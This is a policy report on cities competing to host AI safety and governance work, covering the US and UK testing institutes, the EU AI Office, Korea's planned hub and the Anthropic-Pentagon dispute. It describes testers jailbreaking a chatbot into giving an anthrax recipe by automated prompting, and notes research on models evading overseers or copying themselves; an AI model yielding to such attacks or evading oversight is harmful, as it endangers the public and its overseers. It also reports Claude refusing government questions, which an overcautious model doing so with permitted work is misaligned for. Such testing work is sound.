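# How cities compete to host AI safety research and AI governance, and what hosting achieves

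## What cities compete for when they seek AI safety work

AI safety work aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Part of it is technical research on making AI systems behave as intended and on testing them for dangerous abilities or behaviour. The rest is AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that direct how companies build AI and how people use it, and the research behind them. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an online essay that relies on an insider's impression rather than a count, places most of the people who do this work in San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, with Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge some way behind.

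Other places are now competing to host AI safety and governance work. In the autumn of 2026, the Austrian government proposed Vienna as the seat of a United Nations AI centre, New York State put a body for testing advanced models on a university campus, and half a dozen South Korean local governments were lobbying their national government for a campus of international organisations. These projects have different location requirements, and different people decide where each one goes.

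### Who decides where the work goes

Researchers, and the non-profits that employ many of them, mostly decide for themselves where to locate. They need salaries, the right to live and work in the country, and colleagues. General comfort seems to matter less. The forum post *Where would we set up the next EA hubs*, written for effective altruists (a movement that overlaps heavily with AI safety), considers healthcare and economic regulation. It notes that the movement's existing centres are usually outside the top ten in liveability rankings, and that high-ranking cities such as Vancouver and Vienna usually have few members. Some proposals for new centres don't involve government. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* suggests sending an experienced founder to a city for three to six months, with a budget and a playbook, to start something that a local partner then owns. But governments do take an interest.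 When the American safety non-profit FAR.AI announced its first office abroad in *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), Singapore's Economic Development Board, the state agency that works to attract investors, published the same announcement on its website.

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, put offices where they expect customers or staff. One of them, Anthropic, plans to fill a 16-storey building in Manhattan and reach 1,000 employees in New York in 2026. It wants to be near large clients in finance, health, law and media, according to Infobae's *La inteligencia artificial gana espacio en Nueva York* (2026). KIRO 7's *Anthropic, the company behind AI-chatbot Claude, eyeing expansion* reports that the company was also negotiating for 120,000 square feet in Seattle, a few blocks from Apple, Google and Amazon,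 to hire local engineers.

Officials can only invite a company to come. After Anthropic fell out with the US defence department in early 2026, British civil servants sketched proposals for it that ranged from a bigger London office to a second stock-market listing, and London's mayor wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (City AM, *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*). Anthropic, which had about 200 staff in London, then announced space there for 800 people, but its regional head credited the city's customers and talent (Eastern Eye, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's push to make London their next big base*). The company would probably have given those reasons whether or not the officials had influenced its decision.

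The government that founds a state testing institute simply chooses where to put it. Such a body, often called an AI safety institute whatever its official name, tests advanced models and does or funds research on their risks. New York State placed its new centre for independent tests of frontier systems at the state university in Binghamton, well away from New York City (Daws, 2026, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*). An institute needs skilled testers, secure computers and, above all, access to the models. Its location does not provide that access, and even legal power may not. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and request access to frontier models, yet it has struggled to get that access, including to Anthropic's Mythos model (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*).

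Choosing a host for an intergovernmental body or meeting involves deciding on a country and then a site. Austria's bid to host a UN AI centre in Vienna is still at the first stage. Its government argues that Vienna is one of four UN headquarters cities and already houses two bodies that deal with sensitive technology, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the preparatory commission for the nuclear test-ban treaty. *Österreich schlägt Wien als Sitz für UN-KI-Zentrum vor* (Schwarz-Goerlich, 2026) describes this case and the plan to draft the centre's tasks, structure and funding in 2027. News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* reports that the UN has not made a decision and the cost is not settled. Vienna also has a rival in Geneva, which held the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. A more basic obstacle, according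 to Krone's *Chancellor Wants to Bring UN AI Center to Vienna*, is that neither the United States nor China supports the Finnish-Norwegian appeal for an international AI institution, which Austria hopes to meet with its proposal.

South Korea is further along, and the competition there is between places within the country. Nine international organisations and five development banks have agreed to take part in a "Global AI Hub", and the national government will choose the site, as the prime minister said in The Korea Times' *PM vows to make seamless preparations to launch Global AI Hub* (2026). Goyang, Incheon, Busan, Jeonnam-Gwangju, North Gyeongsang and Jeju wanted to host it or were preparing to bid, according to Segye Ilbo's *고양에 유엔 글로벌 AI 허브를”… 市, 킨텍스 앞세워 유치 총력전*. Incheon gathered the heads of 20 organisations to sign a declaration, put a vice-mayor in charge of its task force and sent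 the science ministry comments on the draft selection criteria, according to OhmyNews' *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 총력... 20개 기관 대표 공동선언*. The ministry is expected to choose the site in the first quarter of 2027.

So cities are mostly applicants, though they can still make local rules. In September 2026 the speaker of New York's city council, Julie Menin, unveiled bills that would require outside validation and a kill switch for AI systems sold in the city. She told Gioino (2026), in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, that she wanted New York to stay the world's AI capital and that guardrails would help because people would trust the product more.

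### What counts as a hub

In this report, an AI safety hub is a city or region where enough AI safety or AI governance work is gathered that its people and institutions regularly draw on one another. There is no minimum size, and regular contact matters more than numbers. Ten researchers who share an office and review each other's experiments come closer to a hub than fifty who have never met. People in the field also use the word more narrowly. In *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, it means a dedicated co-working space, such as Constellation in Berkeley or LISA in London, that houses new organisations, independent researchers and local groups. Such a space can help a city become a hub, but Washington would be one even without it.

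A general AI business centre differs from a centre for AI safety. *The Observer*, a British newspaper, scored 57 cities on investment, innovation and implementation, which covers the institutions, systems and skilled people needed to put AI to work. *East Asian Cities Threaten US AI Dominance* (The Observer, 2026) ranked San Francisco first and New York second, and *Seoul claims top spot in global AI adoption* (Jhoo, 2026) reported that Seoul came third. The rest of the top ten were Tokyo, Singapore, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Beijing, London and Paris. Washington, Brussels and Geneva did not make the top ten, though a great deal of AI governance happens in all three. New York is not among the leaders on the safety list, which fits Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution's description of it as a place for an AI company to work and do business.

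Counting safety papers by city would not give a reliable comparison either. ETO, the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, trained a classifier to identify AI safety articles and warns that its totals are estimates. Its definition of safety includes robustness, bias and explainability, so a university strong in those fields would score well even if nobody there worked on frontier models. The definition mostly excludes public-policy research, so the count would miss much of the work done in Washington and Brussels. ETO also ran the classifier only on English-language articles, which seriously weakens any comparison with Shanghai.

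A frontier developer's sales office is a harder case for the definition. Asia News Network's *Anthropic looks to set up shop in Singapore* reported that, before opening there, Anthropic advertised jobs ranging from finance to product support. Staff like these add to a business centre, not a safety hub. But such offices now tend to open alongside a safety agreement. By Anthropic's own account, Amodei called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business" on the same trip to Tokyo on which he signed a memorandum with Japan's AI safety institute. The Seoul opening also came with a safety memorandum, signed with the science ministry (Anthropic, 2026). In Singapore the agreement promises technical exchanges on model evaluation, testing standards and incident response, but Constantin notes that neither the office nor the agreement came with a headcount. It is sensible to count such an office once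 people in it do safety or governance work with others in the city, rather than when an agreement promising that work is signed.

An annual conference with no permanent staff does not make its host city a hub. Forum Global's *The International AI Summit 26* (2026) advertises a single day of talks in a Brussels hotel, the latest in nine years of such gatherings. Attendees may learn a lot from one another, but they leave afterwards. This is true even of large events. The first UN Global Dialogue brought more than 3,000 participants from 163 countries to Geneva, according to Kurir's *Austrija pokrenula inicijativu*, but if Geneva is a hub, it is because of the people who stayed after the delegates left. Forum Global promotes its summit as coming to "Europe's policymaking capital", which suggests that conferences mostly come to cities that are already hubs.

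The last case is a headquarters whose staff work elsewhere. Researchers count towards the hub where they work, even if their organisation is registered in another city. If a non-profit registered in London has eight researchers in a shared office in Toronto, they belong to Toronto's hub. A legal seat may still matter to the host state for other reasons, such as prestige or a say in the organisation's affairs, but that is a claim about influence and needs its own evidence. South Korea plans a campus built around resident staff of international organisations. On OhmyNews' timetable, the government will pick the site first and settle the staffing afterwards, shortly before the planned opening in the second quarter of 2027. The campus will be called a "hub" from the first day, but whether it is one will depend on who moves in.

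### Why being close might help, and what it costs

Economists use the term "agglomeration" for the gain from being near others in the same line of work. *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003) sorts the mechanisms behind this gain into sharing, matching and learning.

Employers in the same city share a labour market. Safety non-profits often depend on grants, and when one loses its funder, its staff can look for work in the same city without moving their families, provided that other employers are there. Shared facilities are a simpler example. A secure room for testing dangerous models is much like the ice rink in Duranton and Puga's example, which a thousand people can share but nobody can build at a thousandth of the size.

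They also show formally how sharing can make a larger cluster more productive per head. Suppose that producers buy from specialised suppliers, that each supplier has a fixed cost, and that new suppliers can enter freely. Each supplier then ends up the same size however big the cluster grows, so a larger workforce means more kinds of supplier. Producers gain from the wider choice, and total output comes to

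Y = L^(1+ε)

where L is the workforce and ε is a positive number, larger when one supplier's product is a poor substitute for another's. With ε at 0.1, purely for illustration, doubling the workforce multiplies output by about 2.14. In AI safety the suppliers might be small firms that build test suites or recruit expert testers and could not survive on one client. How large ε is for such work is anyone's guess.

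Matching means that people and projects find each other more often and fit better. A testing institute that wants someone who understands both virology and language models is more likely to find one where hundreds of candidates live within commuting distance. Duranton and Puga add that agglomeration eases what economists call hold-up. For example, a researcher who moves to a town with one employer has a weaker position in every later negotiation with that employer, while having five employers nearby makes it safer for her to specialise.

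Enthusiasts for hubs care most about learning, the mechanism that economists understand least. The new London offices of Anthropic and OpenAI are both close to Google DeepMind, so an engineer who notices that a model behaves differently when it is being tested could mention it to a friend at another company months before anyone publishes. It is plausible that this happens, but hard to show how much it matters. Puga (2009), in *The magnitude and causes of agglomeration economies*, judged that the field had good models of sharing and matching "but not a deep enough understanding of learning in cities".

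High rents and crowding weigh against these advantages. Duranton and Puga describe a city's size as a balance between the gains from agglomeration and the drawbacks of congestion, such as long commutes and small plots. Anthropic alone has more than 1.1 million square feet of offices in San Francisco, according to KIRO 7, and a grant-funded non-profit has to find office space and staff housing in the same market.

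*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* warns that too much concentration can also breed groupthink and shared blind spots, and it points to the different priorities of the British and Bay Area communities as a healthy source of argument. The evidence for this is one observer's view. High rent discourages people from moving to a crowded hub, but groupthink adds no such expense and newcomers may even find it pleasant, so the market has no obvious way to correct it.

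### What governments offer

An inducement is anything a government offers to attract people or institutions. The usual ones are grants, visas, premises, tax relief, access to officials and legal privileges (such as an international organisation's immunity from local courts). Some bids include less usual inducements, such as the stock-market listing in Britain's proposals to Anthropic. Goyang is offering the country's largest convention centre and good rail links, and Incheon would let developers try out AI systems at its airport and port, according to Kim (2026), in *인천시, '글로벌 AI 허브' 유치 본격화…다음달 16일 AI 협의체 출범*. A government can also be a customer. Anthropic says more than 1,500 engineers at Singapore's government technology agency use its coding tool.

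National governments control visas, immunities and most tax powers. A city can usually offer buildings, transport, some money and a letter of support from the mayor, which is another reason so much of the competition consists of cities lobbying their own national governments.

People disagree about whether AI safety work is best located near lawmakers, near a government's testers, on neutral ground, at the seat of a new international body, or near the companies that build the models. Each view depends on at least one of three claims that need checking.

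1. Do inducements work? The test is additionality, the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the policy. An office that would have opened anyway does not count, and one that merely moved from another city is displacement, a gain for the host and for nobody else.
2. Does location change research? A hub might help people produce more of the same papers. The stronger claim is that it alters the direction of research, meaning which questions and methods they choose.
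3. Does hosting bring influence? A country can pay for the building, the security and the receptions, and still have no more say over the rules for AI than the delegations that fly in.

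## Washington and Brussels: working where binding decisions are made

The argument for working in Washington or Brussels is that officials there can make a developer do something it does not want to do. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to shut foreign users out of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's strongest models, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. A researcher in Berkeley who finds a dangerous ability in a model can publish the finding and hope the developer acts on it, but one who knows the official drafting such an order might improve it or talk the official out of a bad one.

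IFP, a think tank, applies this argument to the US government. Companies keep much of what they know about their newest models secret, and what gets out circulates among experts rather than officials. Briefings to policymakers are rare and tend to be sanitised. So no part of government has the staff to find out, for example, whether attackers could exploit the AI systems that its agencies already run. IFP's main example is the release of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. Within days, the White House had hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

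Officials in that sort of hurry rely on the people who already work with them. An expert in Oxford may know more, but nobody on the task force is in touch with her. IFP is arguing for experts inside government rather than for a particular city, but most of the jobs it has in mind are in or around Washington.

### How technical people get into Washington

Congress writes statutes and sets budgets, agencies issue orders, and nearby think tanks try to influence both. People who have trained models for a living have no obvious way into these institutions, so several fellowships provide one. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, pays fellows between $78,000 and more than $190,000 a year to work full-time for one or two years in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Its fellows have gone to places including the White House, the Commerce Department and Senate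 committees. TechCongress, a smaller programme, placed its 16th cohort of 15 technologists in House and Senate offices in 2026, according to *Where They're Serving*. They advise on energy, privacy and export controls as well as AI, so their AI work amounts to fewer than 15 full-time jobs.

The available figure for Horizon's total placements is second-hand. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that Horizon placed more than 150 people over three years, in AI, biotechnology and other fields, and that over 90% moved on to full-time policy or government jobs. It also lists $2.9 million in seed funding from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from the foundation Good Ventures. Even if the 90% figure is right, it is weak evidence that the fellowship changed anyone's career, since people who apply for a policy fellowship presumably already wanted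 a policy job.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, criticized the funding, telling the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress and calling it a conflict of interest. The newspaper's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* also reports Horizon's reply that it has no particular policy goals and does not screen applicants for ideology. "The AI industry" is a loose description if the main funders are a grant-maker and a foundation. Stretton's narrower complaint, that fellows work on policies in which their funder has an interest, is harder to dismiss. Even a funder that ignores fellows' opinions influences what Congress spends its time on, because it decides which subjects congressional staff know about.

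Nobody appears to be running a policy to make Washington an AI safety hub, and the city has no equivalent of Incheon's task force. The nearest thing at federal level is the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which recommends bringing frontier expertise into government, but it aims to staff the agencies and its recommendations do not bind them. Philanthropic funders plan for people's careers rather than for the city. The cluster formed because federal power is in Washington, and it would presumably move if Congress and the agencies did.

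### The federal testing body

In November 2023, the United States announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reported that it had about a dozen staff, $10 million and no regulatory powers.

The US AI Safety Institute has since been renamed twice. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". On 29 September 2026, after a White House lunch with AI executives, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (the order's text is in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells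 federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). The body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Testing is still at the core of the centre's current remit, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for abilities that bear on national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also examines foreign models for backdoors. It represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation", which could put it at odds with its counterparts in Brussels.

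Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the third year running at that level, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A loan from a government technology fund brings its available money to about $15 million. IFP estimates that the centre would need $84 million a year to carry out the tasks in the AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a reduced version that would run basic tests and have little contact with industry or foreign partners. NIST plans $28 million for fiscal 2027, according to its *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), which is roughly the cost of the reduced version. IFP is lobbying for a bigger centre, so its estimate is not neutral. But Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman whose bill would put the centre into law and provide $20 million, thinks it will eventually need closer to $100 million.

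The centre lacks authority more than skill. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer, describes a small staff with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. Neither developers nor the rest of the federal government has any legal duty to listen to them. The administration restricted Fable and Mythos in June. The centre seems to have tested the model days earlier, and its director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people with influence over the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and a former AI adviser.

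This is some evidence against the idea that nearness brings influence. Christiano's team worked in the department that issued the order, and apparently even that did not give the team enough influence.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In May the centre announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) described this as a break with the administration's hands-off approach. The Commerce Department removed details of the agreements from its website the same month without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing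 its model assessments. A Republican senator wrote to the White House asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In November the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research.

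In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Supporters think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down its findings to please the industry.

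Both could happen. The move would finally have the testers working beside the decision-makers, which should be a clear gain if proximity is what matters. But a test result is useful to an official partly because the tester had no stake in the answer, and that is harder to believe of someone who reports to the president's staff and can't publish.

### Brussels and the EU AI Office

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, months before the EU's AI Act came into force (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026). The office tests models and studies risks, as the American centre does, but it is also a regulator that supervises the companies providing general-purpose AI models, the kind that frontier developers build.

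Those companies have had legal duties since 2 August 2025 for any model they put on the EU market from that date. For the first year the office could not enforce these duties, but it collected information from providers and held technical discussions with them about compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to formally investigate companies and fine them a share of their worldwide turnover. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had told the European Parliament that from that date companies would have to answer requests for information and, where necessary, provide access to their models (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Companies generally have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. The EU has postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses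 of AI, but not the office's powers over model providers, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

So a specialist who wants her technical judgement to have legal force has a better chance of that in Brussels than in Washington. If she concludes there that a developer has tested a model badly, the developer answers to an authority that can fine it.

The EU AI Office has struggled to recruit. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, which describes the situation around autumn 2025, found lightly taxed salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. An Irish member of the European Parliament said these would count as good pay in almost any other sector. But IFP's cost model for the American centre assumes $195,200 for a typical technical employee, and technical staff at the leading companies can earn seven figures. Hiring takes months, and some candidates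 accept other jobs while they wait. Recruits must also be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities.

Brussels itself also makes recruitment harder. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the European think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe's AI experts tend to leave for the United States or settle in places such as London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam and Barcelona, but not Brussels. Agglomeration therefore tends to work against the office, which has to persuade people to leave the places where their colleagues are. The main thing it can offer them in return is the chance to enforce the Act.

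The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, who came from Oxford and the research organisation RAND. Others came from Google and Britain's testing institute, though at least two staff have left. The European Commission's release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* presents a Professor Abate, a Berkeley-trained specialist in the verification and control of AI systems.

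The office's staff is growing slowly, from more than 125 in 2025 to 140 in 2026, of whom 40 work on AI safety. The European Commission (2026) expects to have about 40 more contract posts for enforcing the Act in 2027, but it is looking for lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technologists. Lawfare cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted 200 in the compliance and safety units. No regulator has done this job before, so neither number is based on experience, but both are far above the 40 people now working on AI safety.

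### Companies without rules, rules without companies

Most frontier developers are American, so Washington could have more direct power over them than Brussels has. But in September 2026, after a run of reports about AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary accord. Two months later, the Associated Press reported that his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. A separate voluntary framework for testing frontier models was ready in August, but the White House had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September.

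Washington can compel companies to act, as it did with the June order against Anthropic. But the administration uses this power case by case, and the decisions rest with a changing handful of advisers. Working in Washington is therefore something of a gamble for a governance specialist. She may spend two years writing memos that nobody reads, or she may happen to know the right person in the week of a crisis. Fellowship placement numbers don't distinguish between these outcomes, because they only count how many people got positions.

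The Act applies to models placed on the EU market wherever the developer has its offices, so it matters less that Brussels hosts few frontier developers. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had signed the code of practice that spells out how to comply. Risto Uuk, who works in Brussels for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, told Transformer that developers had expressed interest in using the code as a baseline worldwide. If they do, a rule drafted in Brussels would change what engineers do in San Francisco. However, Uuk's organisation wants strong rules, and he reported interest from developers rather than a commitment.

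Distance from the developers is a disadvantage for the office. It has to learn how a model works from documents, tests and formal requests, while a regulator near the developers could also hire people who had recently left them. The office had already struggled to get access to Mythos. The powers that should fix this are only a few months old, so the case for Brussels still rests more on what the law permits than on anything the office has made a developer change.

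### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Working close to a government also exposes a company to pressure from it. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Anthropic to loosen its limits on the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic refused. On 3 March the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which allowed the department to bar Anthropic's products from its own work and that of its contractors. British officials began courting the company soon afterwards.

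The government's argument was about reliability. Its evidence, as summarised in Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), was that researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model stopped cooperating mid-operation. That is a reasonable worry for an army, whatever one thinks of the remedy. Anthropic disputed that it posed such a risk and had since resolved the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also argued that the government was punishing it for speaking out.

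Two courts reached different results on the same facts. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but it could not order other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid contractors to do unrelated business with it (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one.

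The two rulings differ largely because the statutes do. The California statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, and nobody showed that Anthropic had hostile motives. The Washington statute covers "any person", and the majority of the appeals court held that a supplier can be a risk without meaning any harm, though the dissenting judge thought this law required malice too. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which matters more to people who work on AI safety. The California judge read the designation as retaliation for public criticism. The Washington majority found no connection to Anthropic's safety advocacy and held that the cause was its refusal of a contract term (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). If the California judge is right, a company that sells to the government takes a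 risk by criticising it, whereas on the appeals court's reading the risk comes from refusing its contract terms. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals ruling, and contractors that relied on Claude for federal work still faced legal risk.

Location has less to do with this than it first appears. Anthropic's main offices are in San Francisco, and the Pentagon's leverage came from its contracts. A London company selling to the same customer could presumably have been treated the same way. The June order on foreign access is a better example of a risk that depends on location, since a government can most easily impose such an order on a company based in its own jurisdiction.

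Working close to power is also risky for individuals. The former officials who described the testing centre to the Associated Press withheld their names because they feared repercussions for the staff still there. Burns had left Anthropic to run the centre, and Straight Arrow News reported that he lost the job because of his ties to the company.

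## London: a government testing institute as the anchor

British officials have no frontier AI law to enforce, and most of the companies they want to influence are American. The case for London is that a country in this position can still have influence if its government employs enough technical people to test the developers' models. Developers have reason to give these people access, because they look for flaws free of charge and some know things about weapons and hacking that a company can't easily learn elsewhere. Good researchers will take the jobs because they can work on unreleased models without having to help sell them. Once enough of them are in one city, small safety organisations will settle nearby to work with them, and other governments will come for advice.

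London started with an advantage because Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and kept it there. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* places DeepMind in the city's "Knowledge Quarter", along with OpenAI and Meta. The government's testing institute could therefore recruit local people who already knew how to build large models. The institute's chief scientist and research director in mid-2026 had between them led teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Oxford.

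### The AI Security Institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit that November. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its testers work in a government building on Parliament Square, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* in The Indian Express.

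The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight* calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing frontier models and says it received £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for between three and four years at £66 million a year. Transformer estimated in July 2026 that the institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, probably because, unlike Transformer's estimate, it leaves out the American centre's loan.

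The institute pays staff below the senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That is well above the EU AI Office's range and close to what IFP assumed for a typical technical employee at the American centre, but far below what AI companies pay. The Indian Express reports that many staff gave up packages worth millions to do what some call a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads a team that attacks models to find their weaknesses, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

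Davies could take the job because the AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, whereas the EU AI Office must hire EU citizens. But some posts need security vetting, which the institute says usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. A foreign specialist may have to wait years before doing the most sensitive work.

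In one session in 2026, four testers asked a chatbot how to make weaponised anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and eventually it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them. It has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours with a later generation of models, a roughly 40-fold improvement. The institute can't take credit for all of that improvement, because the companies had their own reasons to strengthen their safeguards.

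The developers' documents provide better evidence that the testing is useful. According to Transformer, the reports that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre.

The institute's greatest success so far came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public. The institute was the only government body outside the United States given access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, and she planned to cooperate on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

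The institute has had trouble keeping its leaders. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, which gave the institute direct access to Downing Street. At the end of September 2026 she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford University (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By late November the institute also listed Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. Much of the institute's standing with developers came from a few well-known people like these, and a bigger budget won't automatically attract replacements.

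### The change of name

In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw these changes as part of an effort to align with the Trump administration. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

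Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, said that a narrower remit risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed. He pointed to well-established evidence that AI systems can amplify bias and lead to discrimination. When the government announced the change, the testing institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. That was only partly true, because Sunak's government had asked it to study social harms and it had invited grant applications on them.

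Meyer also thought that the institute no longer seemed to be studying whether AI might escape human control, but the AI Security Institute now lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas, including whether a model could copy itself or evade its overseers. It also studies how AI could influence people's views, which is a social harm by most definitions. The institute did lose its work on bias, so a researcher who works on discrimination has less reason to move to London for it than she had in 2024.

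### From a training course to a job

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023, is a shared office for small safety organisations, training programmes and independent researchers. Its founders, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, argued that London had many capable engineers who wanted to work on safety but could not or would not move to the Bay Area because of visas, partners or family. They also noted that researchers and policymakers in London were within 30 minutes of one another.

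A software engineer new to AI safety might start with an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, learn the field's engineering skills at ARENA, and then do a supervised research project through LASR Labs or MATS, a mentoring programme whose extension phase runs in London. All four have used LISA's building. According to LISA's founders, many strong people get stuck after this training because there are more trained researchers than jobs. Those who continue alone tend to be less productive and lose time to tasks such as setting up a legal entity that can receive a grant.

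LISA tries to help people across this gap. It offers a desk, help with immigration and colleagues who will criticise an idea over lunch, and it planned to let new projects receive grants through its own legal entity. Our engineer might then join Apollo Research, a resident organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour and is a partner of the government's institute. From there, the engineer could move to the institute or to a developer without leaving London. Duranton and Puga's sharing and matching would look much like this in practice.

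Little published evidence shows that people complete this route. Fox and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the institute and several universities have hired LISA residents, but give no numbers. LISA mostly admits people who already have a record of good safety research, and many of them would presumably have found jobs anyway. To measure its effect, LISA would need to follow similar applicants who did not get a desk.

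London would probably have had an AI safety cluster without the institute, though a smaller one. LISA opened two months before Sunak announced the institute, although the taskforce already existed. When LISA's founders listed London's advantages, they put the frontier developers' offices first, local talent second and the government third. The institute has given the cluster an important employer and partner.

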